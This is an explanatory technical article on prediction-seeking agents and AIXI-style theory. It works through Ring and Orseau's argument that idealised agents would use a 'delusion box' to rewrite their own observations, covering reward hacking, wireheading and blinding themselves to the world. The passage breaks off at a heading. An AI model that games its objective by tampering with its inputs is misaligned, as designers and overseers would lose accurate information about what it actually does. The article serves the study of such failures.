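# Prediction-seeking agents and the incentive to make observations predictable

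## Agents, observations and utility functions

A prediction-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial agent whose only aim is to predict its next observation correctly. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau defined it in 2011 in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, drawing on the mathematical study of how agents with unlimited computing power would behave if they pursued a given aim perfectly. An agent that can influence its own observations can predict well either by learning how the world works or by arranging to observe something very easy to predict, such as an endless run of zeros. Ring and Orseau argued that the agent would do the second, and would stop receiving information about the world as a result.

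Does that conclusion follow from the definition of the agent, and what assumptions does it depend on? Do real systems, such as models trained only to predict text or software that ranks social media posts, acquire the same incentive to make their observations predictable?

### The loop of action and observation

At each time step t, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns an observation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives moving a limb as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The sequence of all actions and observations so far is the history, written h. The agent has no other access to the world, so it can learn only from h.

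Many papers in this field use "percept" for everything the agent receives at one step and "observation" for the part that is not reward. Ring and Orseau use "observation" for everything the agent receives, including any reward, and the word has that meaning below.

The theory treats the environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with a history of actions and observations if, given those actions, it outputs exactly those observations. The agent does not know which program is the real one, so it starts with all programs as candidates and drops each one that is inconsistent with its history.

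This assumes that a computer could in principle generate the world. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that this is a weak assumption because every physical system we know of follows rules precise enough to compute. The assumption also allows for random environments, since a weighted mixture of deterministic programs can stand in for one. For example, someone who is 60% sure that a cat is behind a door and 40% sure that it is a dog holds two hypotheses that involve no chance, yet the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 for a cat.

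### A prior that favours short programs

Before the first observation the agent needs a starting probability for each program. This is its prior, written ρ. The notation ρ(h) stands for the total prior probability of all programs consistent with the history h. If the agent now takes action a, the probability of observing o next is

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / ρ(ha)

The agent takes the programs that have not yet been ruled out and calculates what share of their total weight belongs to those that output o.

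Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known prior in 1964. Solomonoff induction gives a program of length n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which Rathmanner and Hutter explain as the chance of writing that exact program by flipping a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so every program that fits the data keeps some probability, but simple explanations count for much more than complicated ones.

As a small example of how the learning works, suppose there are only four candidate programs, with invented lengths, and no actions.

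| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 0 0 0 0 0 0 … | 1 bit | 8/16 |
| B: repeat 01 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 … | 2 bits | 4/16 |
| C: repeat 011 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 … | 4 bits | 1/16 |
| D: repeat 010 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 … | 4 bits | 1/16 |

Suppose D is the real environment. All four programs output 0 as the first bit, so observing it rules none of them out. For the second bit, A outputs 0 and the other three output 1. A has weight 8/16 out of a total of 14/16, so the best prediction is 0. The actual bit is 1, which rules out A. B and D together have 5/16 out of the remaining 6/16, and both output 0 as the third bit, so the prediction is 0. This is correct, and observing the bit also rules out C. For the fourth bit, B outputs 1 and D outputs 0. B has four times the weight of D, so the prediction is 1. The actual bit is 0, which rules out B. Only D remains, so there will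 be no more errors.

Each wrong prediction removed more than half of the remaining weight. In general, a wrong prediction removes at least half, because the predictor always picks the most probable observation and any other observation has a probability of at most one half. The real program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below that program's weight, and this limits the number of halvings. Ring and Orseau put the number of errors in an environment q at roughly −log ρ(q), a result they take from Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). With Solomonoff's weights and logarithms to base 2, this is the length of the program. If a 100-bit program generates everything the agent will ever see, the agent makes at most about 100 wrong predictions, however long it runs.

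Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound for probabilities. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the errors over all time add up to at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictor becomes nearly certain of the correct next symbol.

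Both results concern only the observations the agent receives. For example, an agent that never opens a door makes no prediction errors about the room behind it, even though it learns nothing about the room.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs. A computer can approximate the sum from below ever more closely by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

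### Surprisal and entropy

Some sources stay unpredictable however much an observer learns about them. Information theory measures how unpredictable an observation is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an observation with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits.

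The entropy of a source is its average surprisal for an observer who knows the true probabilities. With a fair coin, heads and tails each have a surprisal of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per flip. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32 bits. The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per flip.

An observer who wrongly takes this second coin for a fair one has an average surprisal of 1 bit. Watching more flips will correct the mistake and bring the average down to 0.47 bits. Further study can't lower it any more, but swapping the coin for one with two heads brings it to zero.

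The same is true if we count correct guesses. An observer who knows the coin's bias and always guesses heads is still wrong in a tenth of the flips. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that if a predictor who knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E. Learning can therefore bring an agent's error count close to that of the best-informed predictor, but an agent that wants fewer errors than that has to change what it observes.

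### How an agent chooses

To choose actions, an agent needs a utility function and a horizon as well as predictions. The utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each history, and the horizon fixes how many future steps count. Ring and Orseau write the horizon as a weight w(t, k), where t is the current step and k a future one. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for every step up to m steps ahead and 0 after that.

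The agent takes the action with the highest expected value. Two equations define that value, where |h| is the length of the history h:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first equation gives the value of taking action a after history h. The agent calculates the value of the history that would result from each possible observation, then averages these values using its own probabilities. The second equation gives the value of a history, which is its utility, weighted by the horizon, plus the value of the best next action. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation extends through all possible futures up to the horizon.

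Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step, and its utility at that step is the payout it observes. The blue lever always pays 0.6. The red lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives each case a probability of one half. If only one step counts, blue is better, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.5 for red. If two steps count, pulling blue twice yields 1.2. Pulling red first yields 2 if red pays 1, because the agent then pulls it again, and 0.6 if red pays 0, because the agent then switches to blue. The expected utility of pulling red first is 1.3, so the agent pulls red. It needs no separate drive to explore, because it values information only to the extent that the information raises its expected utility over the steps that count.

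The utility function depends only on the history. If two very different worlds would produce the same history, the agent gets the same utility in both. What the designer hoped to achieve in the world therefore affects the agent's utility only if it shows up in the agent's observations.

### AIXI and the four agents of 2011

The standard agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights as its prior and the reward contained in each observation as its utility. It is the ideal case of an agent that maximises reward in a world it initially knows nothing about. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt still call it the "theoretical gold standard" for intelligent behaviour.

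AIXI is also uncomputable. Leike and Hutter showed that, for AIXI as usually defined, no program can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on the agent's next action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and checking whether they do can take forever. A computer can approximate a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but it cannot detect when its guess has become good enough. Hutter describes a much cruder approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without knowing the rules.

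Ring and Orseau use uncomputable agents because, they note, only these are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the theoretical limits of computable agents. Their results therefore describe what an aim favours when an agent pursues it without mistakes, and a real system may fall short of that in many ways.

Their paper compares four agents that share the equations above and differ only in utility function and horizon. The reward-seeking agent, which they call the reinforcement-learning agent, gets utility equal to the reward number in its latest observation. The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and gets more the sooner that happens. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its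 environment.

Ring and Orseau wrote the paper as one of a pair for AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Ring was then at the IDSIA research institute in Lugano, and Orseau was at AgroParisTech in Paris. The two papers won the conference's prize for theory. In their *Prizes* announcement, the organisers commended the pair for helping to connect the abstract mathematics with building such systems in the real world. The paper is fairly informal, and presents most of its results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs.

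The two papers were distinctive in dropping the standard theory's assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. Under that assumption, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, but nothing in the environment can affect the agent itself or the channel between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running the player. Ring and Orseau called the assumption unrealistic. A robot's camera, wiring and memory are physical objects in the world, and a capable robot could gain access to them. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring warned that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something outside it might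 alter its computer or memory.

Orseau and Ring gave up the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment in stages. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the environment can read the agent's code but not change it. The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, first lets the agent rewrite its own observations through a "delusion box", then lets the environment overwrite the agent's code. In their 2012 paper, the environment computes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

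The argument about prediction applies mainly to the stage with the delusion box, which departs only slightly from the standard theory. The agent can now act on the channel that carries its observations, but it still cannot alter its code, utility function, memory or computing power. The equations stay the same because a world that contains a delusion box is one more program among those the agent already considers.

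## The utility function that rewards correct prediction

Ring and Orseau give the prediction-seeking agent a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. Its prediction, written ô, is the observation with the highest probability given the history so far:

ô = argmaxₒ ρ(o | h)

Here "argmax" means the observation o with the largest probability. The horizon weights each of the next m steps equally, so the agent tries to make as many correct predictions as possible over those steps.

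A fixed rule computes the agent's predictions from ρ, so the agent chooses only its actions, such as where to point a camera. The rule already picks the most probable observation, so the agent can't do better at a given step by predicting differently. It can only choose actions that make the predictions correct more often.

### When the agent receives its utility

An agent that is about to switch off a lamp should predict darkness, but a prediction based on h alone ignores the action it has just chosen. Ring and Orseau sometimes write histories that end with an action, so they may have meant to include it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, includes it explicitly. If a is the agent's action after history h, his version is

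u(h) = 1 if the observation after ha equals argmaxₒ ρ(o | ha), and 0 otherwise

This creates a problem of timing. The history h contains neither the action a nor the observation that follows it, so the agent can't work out u(h) from h, as the value equations require. The solution is to credit the utility one step later, when the observation has arrived. Hibbard does this in a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the notation used here, his corrected version is

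u(hao) = 1 if o = argmaxₒ′ ρ(o′ | ha), and 0 otherwise

After history h, the agent takes action a and observes o. It gets utility 1 if o is the observation that ρ ranked highest just before o arrived. Moving this utility by one step shifts the end of the horizon by one step but doesn't change the agent's goal.

Hibbard describes an agent that maximises the predictive accuracy of its learned model. That accuracy covers only the observations the agent receives, which depend partly on its actions.

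### The value of being certain

Suppose that only the next step counts. The value of an action is then the average utility over all the observations that might follow it:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · u(hao)

The utility is 1 for the predicted observation and 0 for every other one, so only one term of the sum remains:

v(ha) = ρ(ô | ha) = maxₒ ρ(o | ha)

The expected utility of an action is therefore the highest probability that ρ gives to any single observation after it. The agent takes the action after which it is most certain of what it will observe.

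For example, suppose the agent can point its camera at a fair coin, at a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, or at a blank wall, and already knows how all three behave. With the fair coin, either prediction has a 0.5 chance of being correct, so the expected utility is 0.5. With the biased coin, the agent predicts heads, and the expected utility is 0.9. The wall looks the same every time, so its expected utility is 1.0, and the agent chooses to look at it.

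The utility function rewards the agent for correct predictions, not for how much it knows. An agent that understood a fair coin perfectly would still predict only about half of its flips correctly.

Ring and Orseau also mention a "surprise-seeking" agent, which gets utility 1 whenever its observation differs from the prediction. Its expected utility for one step is 1 minus the probability of the most likely observation, so it ranks the three options in the opposite order: 0.5 for the fair coin, 0.1 for the biased coin and 0 for the wall. A fair die would rank above all three, because a prediction about a die is wrong five times out of six.

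The agent uses its own probabilities in these calculations, and they may be wrong. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9 expects a utility of 0.99 from the coin but gets 0.9 on average. If it keeps watching the coin, its estimate will improve.

### Planning over several steps

When more steps count, the agent may have a reason to learn, as with the two levers. Suppose it can watch either the biased coin or a lamp behind a shutter. The lamp is either always on or always off, and the agent gives each case a probability of one half. If only one step counts, the coin is better, with 0.9 expected correct predictions against 0.5 for the lamp. But after one look at the lamp, the agent knows whether it is on or off, and every later prediction about it will be correct. Over m steps, the agent expects m − 0.5 correct predictions from the lamp and 0.9m from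 the coin. The two are equal at five steps, and the lamp is better beyond that.

The agent therefore accepts an even chance of an early mistake in return for certainty later. But if we add the blank wall to its options, the wall gives m correct predictions out of m, which is better than the lamp for any number of steps, so the agent has no reason to find out whether the lamp is on.

### The logarithmic version

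A utility that depends only on whether the guess was right ignores how confident the agent was. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.51 makes the same prediction as one that gives it 0.99. A common alternative uses the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed:

u(hao) = log₂ ρ(o | ha)

This utility is the negative of the surprisal. Its highest possible value is 0, which the agent receives for an observation it was certain of. It has no lower bound, so a designer would have to cap and rescale it to fit Ring and Orseau's framework, in which utilities lie between 0 and 1.

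Let P stand for the true probabilities of the next observation and Q for the agent's beliefs about it. The average score is then

Σₒ P(o) · log₂ Q(o) = −H(P) − D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the beliefs Q fit the true probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σₒ P(o) · log₂ (P(o) / Q(o))

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the divergence as the average extra surprisal of an observer who believes Q when the true probabilities are P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. The formula for the average score follows from writing log₂ Q(o) as log₂ P(o) minus log₂ (P(o) / Q(o)) and averaging both terms using P.

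For the biased coin and the wall, the two quantities add up as follows, in bits:

| Situation | Entropy of the source | Divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, which the agent believes to be fair | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Biased coin, after learning | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Blank wall, which the agent knows to be blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning reduces the divergence by bringing the agent's beliefs closer to the true probabilities. The agent can reduce the entropy only by input control, which means changing what it will observe. It might look somewhere else, alter the thing it is looking at or, if it has a delusion box, rewrite the observation before receiving it. Input control also takes some learning. An agent that looks at a blank wall to get predictable observations has to know that the wall is blank, but it can stay ignorant of everything else.

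The agent can't detect this split when it estimates its score one step ahead, because it has only its own beliefs to use. *Decision, Inference, and Information* notes that the expected logarithmic score of a set of beliefs, calculated from those same beliefs, is minus their entropy, so the score measures how certain the agent is. The unexplored lamp and the fair coin therefore have the same expected score for the next step, −1 bit, although watching would remove only the uncertainty about the lamp.

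An agent that plans far enough ahead prefers the lamp to the biased coin. Over three steps, an agent with the logarithmic utility loses 1 bit in total on the lamp, all of it on the first look, and about 1.41 bits on the biased coin. It therefore prefers the lamp if it plans at least three steps ahead. With the right-or-wrong utility, it must plan at least six steps ahead.

The two utilities can also rank sources differently. Suppose a screen shows the same picture 60% of the time and otherwise shows one of 16 other pictures, each equally likely. The right-or-wrong agent prefers this screen to a fair coin, since it can predict 60% of the pictures and only 50% of the flips. The logarithmic agent prefers the coin, because the screen's entropy is about 2.6 bits and the coin's is 1 bit. Both agents give their highest score to a source they can predict with certainty, so both prefer the blank wall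 to the screen or the coin.

Ring and Orseau treat the real environment as a single deterministic program, which complicates applying this split to their agents. For an observer who knew that program, the environment would have no entropy. But a program that reproduces a long run of fair coin flips almost always has to be about as long as the run. The agent would have to learn roughly one new bit for every flip, and its predictions of the next flip would not improve. For the agent, such a source is as unpredictable as a truly random one.

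### Honest forecasts and easy questions

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe. The computer scientist John McCarthy helped develop the idea in a 1956 paper, which he later described in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. In the letter, McCarthy (1981) imagines paying a weatherman based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first problem is to find a payment that motivates the weatherman to report the probabilities he actually holds.

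Some obvious payment rules fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose the weatherman thinks that rain has a probability of 0.7, and his pay equals the probability he announced for the outcome that occurs. If he announces 0.7, his expected pay is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If he announces that rain is certain, his expected pay is 0.7, so he does better by exaggerating.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A weatherman who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if he announces 0.7, 0.25 if he announces 0.5 and 0.30 if he announces 1. His expected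 penalty is lowest when he announces his real belief.

Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never reduce the expected penalty by reporting something other than their beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report increases it. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Ring and Orseau's right-or-wrong utility is proper but not strictly proper, since beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same guess.

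Every proper scoring rule has its own version of entropy and divergence. The entropy is the expected penalty for an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and the divergence is the extra expected penalty for reporting the wrong ones. If the true probability of rain is q and the forecast is p, the Brier score's entropy is q(1 − q) and its divergence is (p − q)². Of the weatherman's expected penalty of 0.30 for announcing certain rain, 0.21 is unavoidable and 0.09 comes from the false report.

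A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty for any given source. The definition does not limit how much that minimum varies between sources. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a penalty of 0.25 on the fair coin, 0.09 on the biased coin and 0 on the wall. Forecasters who can choose what to forecast therefore gain by choosing the wall, even though the rule is proper.

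Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe this problem on websites where people compete to forecast world events. They prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and whose current average is 0.09, should answer only questions whose true probability is below 10% or above 90%. If an event has a probability of 30%, she should skip the question even if she knows that figure exactly, because her expected penalty of 0.21 would raise her average. They find a similar incentive on sites that compare each forecaster with the crowd. If the crowd is already confident and correct, even a perfect forecast can improve on it only slightly, which may be too little to help her average.

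Sempere and Lawsen object that people who need forecasts need answers to particular questions, and a platform shouldn't reward skill at finding easier ones. The prediction-seeking agent also has an incentive to find easier questions. But it must make a prediction at every step, so it can avoid an observation that is hard to predict only by acting so that it receives a different one.

McCarthy recognised that the weatherman's employer wants more than honest reports. The weatherman can also carry out experiments at some cost to himself, and the employer wants him to carry out the ones that are worth their cost to the business. The solution in McCarthy's letter amounts to selling the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather, so that he bears the consequences of bad information himself. The prediction-seeking agent has no comparable stake in anything beyond its score,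 so it has no reason to investigate a question it can avoid.

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast can't affect the event it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated openly in 1956 (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that without this assumption, even strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. Ring and Orseau's agent can change its observations through its actions, even if its predictions have no effect on the world.

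### A predictor that only watches

If the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, the probability ρ(o | ha) of each observation o is the same for every action a, and so is the highest of these probabilities. Every action then has the same value, now and at every later step, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

A predictor in this position can't change the entropy of its source, so it can improve its average score only by reducing the divergence, which means making its beliefs more accurate. Solomonoff induction on a fixed sequence works like this. So does the basic training of a language model, which learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Levine explains that the average surprisal in this training is the entropy of human writing, which the model can't affect, plus the divergence between human writing and the model's predictions.

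An agent rewarded for correct predictions will therefore control its inputs only if it can affect its observations and chooses its actions to raise its score.

### An agent that knows the true environment

Ring and Orseau compare each of their learning agents with an ideal, "informed" version that already knows the true environment. They write μ for the beliefs of an agent that gives the true program a probability of 1. To define the informed agent, they replace ρ with μ in the equation for the value of an action. The informed agent therefore knows which observation each action will bring, but the informed prediction-seeking agent still uses ρ to make its predictions.

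Ring and Orseau keep ρ in the informed agent's utility function, where it determines which prediction counts as correct. If they replaced ρ there too, the agent would predict perfectly by using what it knows. It would then get utility 1 at every step whatever it did, so all its actions would be equally good. The two agents would also have different utility functions, and the informed agent's choices would no longer show which actions are best for an agent that is still learning.

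The informed agent plans with perfect knowledge on behalf of a predictor that makes mistakes. When only one step counts, an action is worth 1 if it leads to the observation that ρ ranks highest, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a machine flips the biased coin once per step, whether or not the camera is pointing at it. The predictor expects heads whenever the camera points at the coin and a blank wall whenever the camera points at the wall. The informed agent knows how every flip will land, so it can make all its predictions correct by pointing the camera at the coin for heads and at the wall for tails. The predictor never sees tails, so it may come to believe the coin always lands heads. The agent knows this is false but has no reason to correct the mistake, because its utility depends only on whether the predictions match the observations.

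Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave more and more like the informed one as it gains experience, though they do not prove this.

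## The delusion box and the argument that the agent will use it

A camera pointed at a blank wall gives predictable observations only while nothing moves in front of it. Ring and Orseau asked how their four agents would behave if they could rewrite their observations directly. They call any mechanism that allows this a "delusion box". A robot could build a crude one by taping a photograph over its lens or feeding a recording into its camera cable.

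Ring and Orseau were concerned with shortcuts. They give the example of a robot whose designer wants it to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon find that it does best by turning in circles. Under many utility functions, an agent could take a similar shortcut by rewriting its own observations, because utility depends on the history and the history contains only what the agent receives.

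### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is everything behind the box, and at each step it outputs an inner observation, written oᵉ. The box turns this into the observation o that the agent receives:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent supplies the function d as a program, so each action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d goes to the box and aᵉ to the inner environment. For example, a robot might turn its camera left while instructing the box to make every image black.

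The box starts with the identity function, d(oᵉ) = oᵉ, which leaves every observation unchanged. The agent observes the inner environment as if there were no box until it sends a different program. It sends a program at every step, so it can go back to the identity function at any time.

The model assumes that the inner environment can't read the program and that the box always runs the program correctly. The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts, and has to learn this from its history, like everything else.

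The simplest useful program is a constant one, such as "output 0 whatever comes in". With some invented inner observations, it works like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner observation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Received with the identity program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Received with the constant program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows what the constant program does will predict 0 at every step and always be right. Over m steps it gets a utility of m, the highest possible, regardless of the inner environment.

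Other programs would work too, such as one that alternates between 0 and 1 or one that outputs whichever observation the agent currently predicts. But at any single step, the box can guarantee a correct prediction only by outputting the predicted observation regardless of what the inner environment does. A program that does this passes on no information about the inner observation. If the agent lets through an inner observation that it is unsure about, it risks an error.

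### The argument for Statement 3

Ring and Orseau's Statement 3 is that the prediction-seeking agent will use the delusion box. Their argument has four premises:

- The agent can control its observations, because its environment contains a box.
- The agent has come to believe this. More exactly, programs that contain a box hold more than half the weight of all the programs still consistent with its history.
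- Only the observations that the agent receives count towards its utility.
- The agent would make more errors if it left its observations alone.

They conclude that the agent will immediately program the box to output a predictable sequence, which wipes out the observations from the inner environment.

The premise about received observations follows from the agent's definition. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare self-delusion to looking inside a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. You would know exactly what you were going to see, even if the fridge were empty. The prediction-seeking agent gets full utility in that situation.

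The figure of one half comes from the agent's rule of predicting the most probable observation. Suppose it sends the program "output 0". Every hypothesis with a working box then implies that the next observation will be 0. If these hypotheses have more than half the weight, 0 is the most probable observation, so the agent predicts it. If they have less, the agent may predict something else, and it will be wrong when the box outputs 0.

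However, predicting 0 after sending the program is not the same as preferring to send it. Suppose the agent gives the box a probability of 0.6, and its alternative is the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If only the next step counts, the constant program has an expected utility of 0.6 and the coin has 0.9, so the agent watches the coin. Over m steps, it can try the program once and see whether it works. If there is a box, all m predictions are correct. If there isn't, the agent makes at worst one error and then watches the coin for the other m − 1 steps. The expected number of correct predictions is

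0.6m + 0.4 × 0.9(m − 1) = 0.96m − 0.36

The coin gives 0.9m. The two options are equal at six steps, and trying the box is better over longer horizons. Ring and Orseau don't make this calculation, but it shows that the agent will use the box "immediately" only if its horizon is long enough to make trying the box better than its alternatives.

Hibbard, who restates the arguments for Statements 1 to 3, notes that they are written formally but are not complete proofs.

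### Counting the errors

The premise that ordinary observations would cause more errors depends on the earlier halving argument, which limits the number of errors to −log₂ ρ(q), where q is the real program.

Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, shows that a predictor can make far fewer errors by consulting all the remaining programs at once. With a million candidates, a predictor that uses the first program in a list until it fails, then moves on to the next, may make almost a million errors. Following the majority limits this to at most about 20, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

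Now suppose that the full environment, with all its detail, has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose also that all the programs containing a box have a total weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. The total is much larger because it includes many programs with a simpler inner environment than the real one. The bounds are then

−log₂ 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1,000 errors to learn the full environment

−log₂ 2⁻⁵⁰ = 50 errors to learn that some box exists

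Ring and Orseau argue that the agent needs fewer errors to conclude that its environment has a box than to identify the real environment. They skip a step, because the programs with a box model the inner environment in different ways. While the box runs the identity program, a wrong prediction can eliminate programs with a box as well as programs without one. After 50 such errors, the agent may be no more convinced that a box exists than it was at the start.

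The bound of 50 holds if the agent sends the constant program at every step. All the programs with a box then output 0, whatever they imply about the inner environment, so no observation can eliminate any of them. The remaining weight never falls below 2⁻⁵⁰, and the agent makes at most 50 errors, however long it runs, without having to find out which of these programs is the real one. This assumes that every program in the set responds to the same instruction. If some boxes need a different instruction, the programs with those boxes form a separate set with its own weight and bound.

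Both figures are upper limits, so comparing them doesn't prove that the agent would make more errors without the box. In the example with four programs, the real program was 4 bits long but caused only two errors. A 1,000-bit program might output only zeros for a thousand years before doing anything complicated. But Hutter notes that for most environments, the number of errors must grow roughly with the environment's complexity, whatever method the predictor uses. So the comparison is reasonable for a typical complicated environment, but it can fail for a particular one.

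### Predictable and noisy environments

The agent's gain from the box depends on whether the inner environment eventually becomes predictable. Ring and Orseau don't separate the two cases, but the error bounds imply very different results.

If a 1,000-bit deterministic program generates the inner observations, an agent that never touches the box makes at most 1,000 errors over all time, so the box can't save it more than that. The possible gain also shrinks as the agent learns, because its predictions approach certainty. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that they do so even for observations many steps ahead. An agent that had learned this much before it found a box would expect almost the same score with or without the box.

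If the two options were exactly equal, the agent's choice would be arbitrary. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, so the designer's ordering of the actions would decide whether the agent kept watching the world.

An agent that finds the box early has a reason to use it. If it has made 100 errors and may make up to 900 more, it can avoid the remaining errors by using the box now. But it then stops learning about the inner environment, so it never reaches the point where the box would make no difference.

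When observations are noisy, the agent keeps gaining from the delusion box indefinitely. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the example of a dealer who throws one of two dice, choosing between them by a fixed rule. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has the reverse. Even a predictor who knows the rule is wrong in about a third of the throws. With the constant program, an agent would avoid about 100 errors in every 300 throws.

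A predictor who knew the rule would make about a million errors over three million throws. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, Hutter's bound implies that Solomonoff induction would make at most about 53,000 more errors than that, leaving aside a small constant. Better knowledge of the rule could prevent only those 53,000 errors, while the box could also prevent the other million.

If a deterministic program generates even the dice throws, as in Ring and Orseau's framework, the program's length in bits still limits the number of errors. But a program for three million throws would usually need more than 2.7 million bits, and a limit of 2.7 million errors is too high to matter in practice. The agent therefore has a lasting reason to use the box.

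### Agents that seek rewards or goals

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will also use the box. This agent can program the box to put the maximum reward of 1 into every observation. Ring and Orseau work out how confident it has to be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which allows the agent a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when

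P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3, when the average reward is 0.5. It rises to about 0.91 when the average reward is 0.9, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain. For any average below 1, the threshold is below 1. Hibbard adds that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it needs to by exploring.

The true threshold may be lower, because Ring and Orseau deliberately chose assumptions that favor not using the box. If the agent expected an average reward of 0.5 whether or not a box existed, and only one step counted, it would use the box once P was above 0.5. They claim only that the agent will start using the box no later than the threshold they give.

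Statement 2 concerns the goal-seeking agent, whose utility halves with each step it takes to reach its goal. Suppose the goal is to observe a finished tower, and building one takes ten steps. The box can show the agent a finished tower after one step. Observing the tower after one step has 2⁹ = 512 times the utility of observing it after ten, so the agent prefers the box if it assigns a probability greater than 1/512 to the box existing.

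Ring and Orseau expect only the knowledge-seeking agent to avoid constant use of the box. The other three use it, but the reward-seeking agent can do so while still observing the world. Its observation consists of a reward and other information, such as a camera image, and it can instruct the box to change the reward to 1 and leave the image unchanged.

The prediction-seeking agent can't divide its observation in this way, because it gets utility only if it predicts the whole observation correctly. To be certain of full utility, it has to replace every part of the observation that it can't already predict, and those are the only parts it could learn from. Ring and Orseau describe the prediction-seeking and goal-seeking agents as blinding themselves to the real world. They compare using the box to using drugs, and consider these two agents closer to human drug users than the reward-seeking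 agent is, because the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information.

The reward-seeking agent sees clearly, but that doesn't make the agent useful to its designer. It gets a reward of 1 whatever the image shows, so the image matters to it only if something could interfere with its future rewards, for example by altering its code.

### How this relates to wireheading

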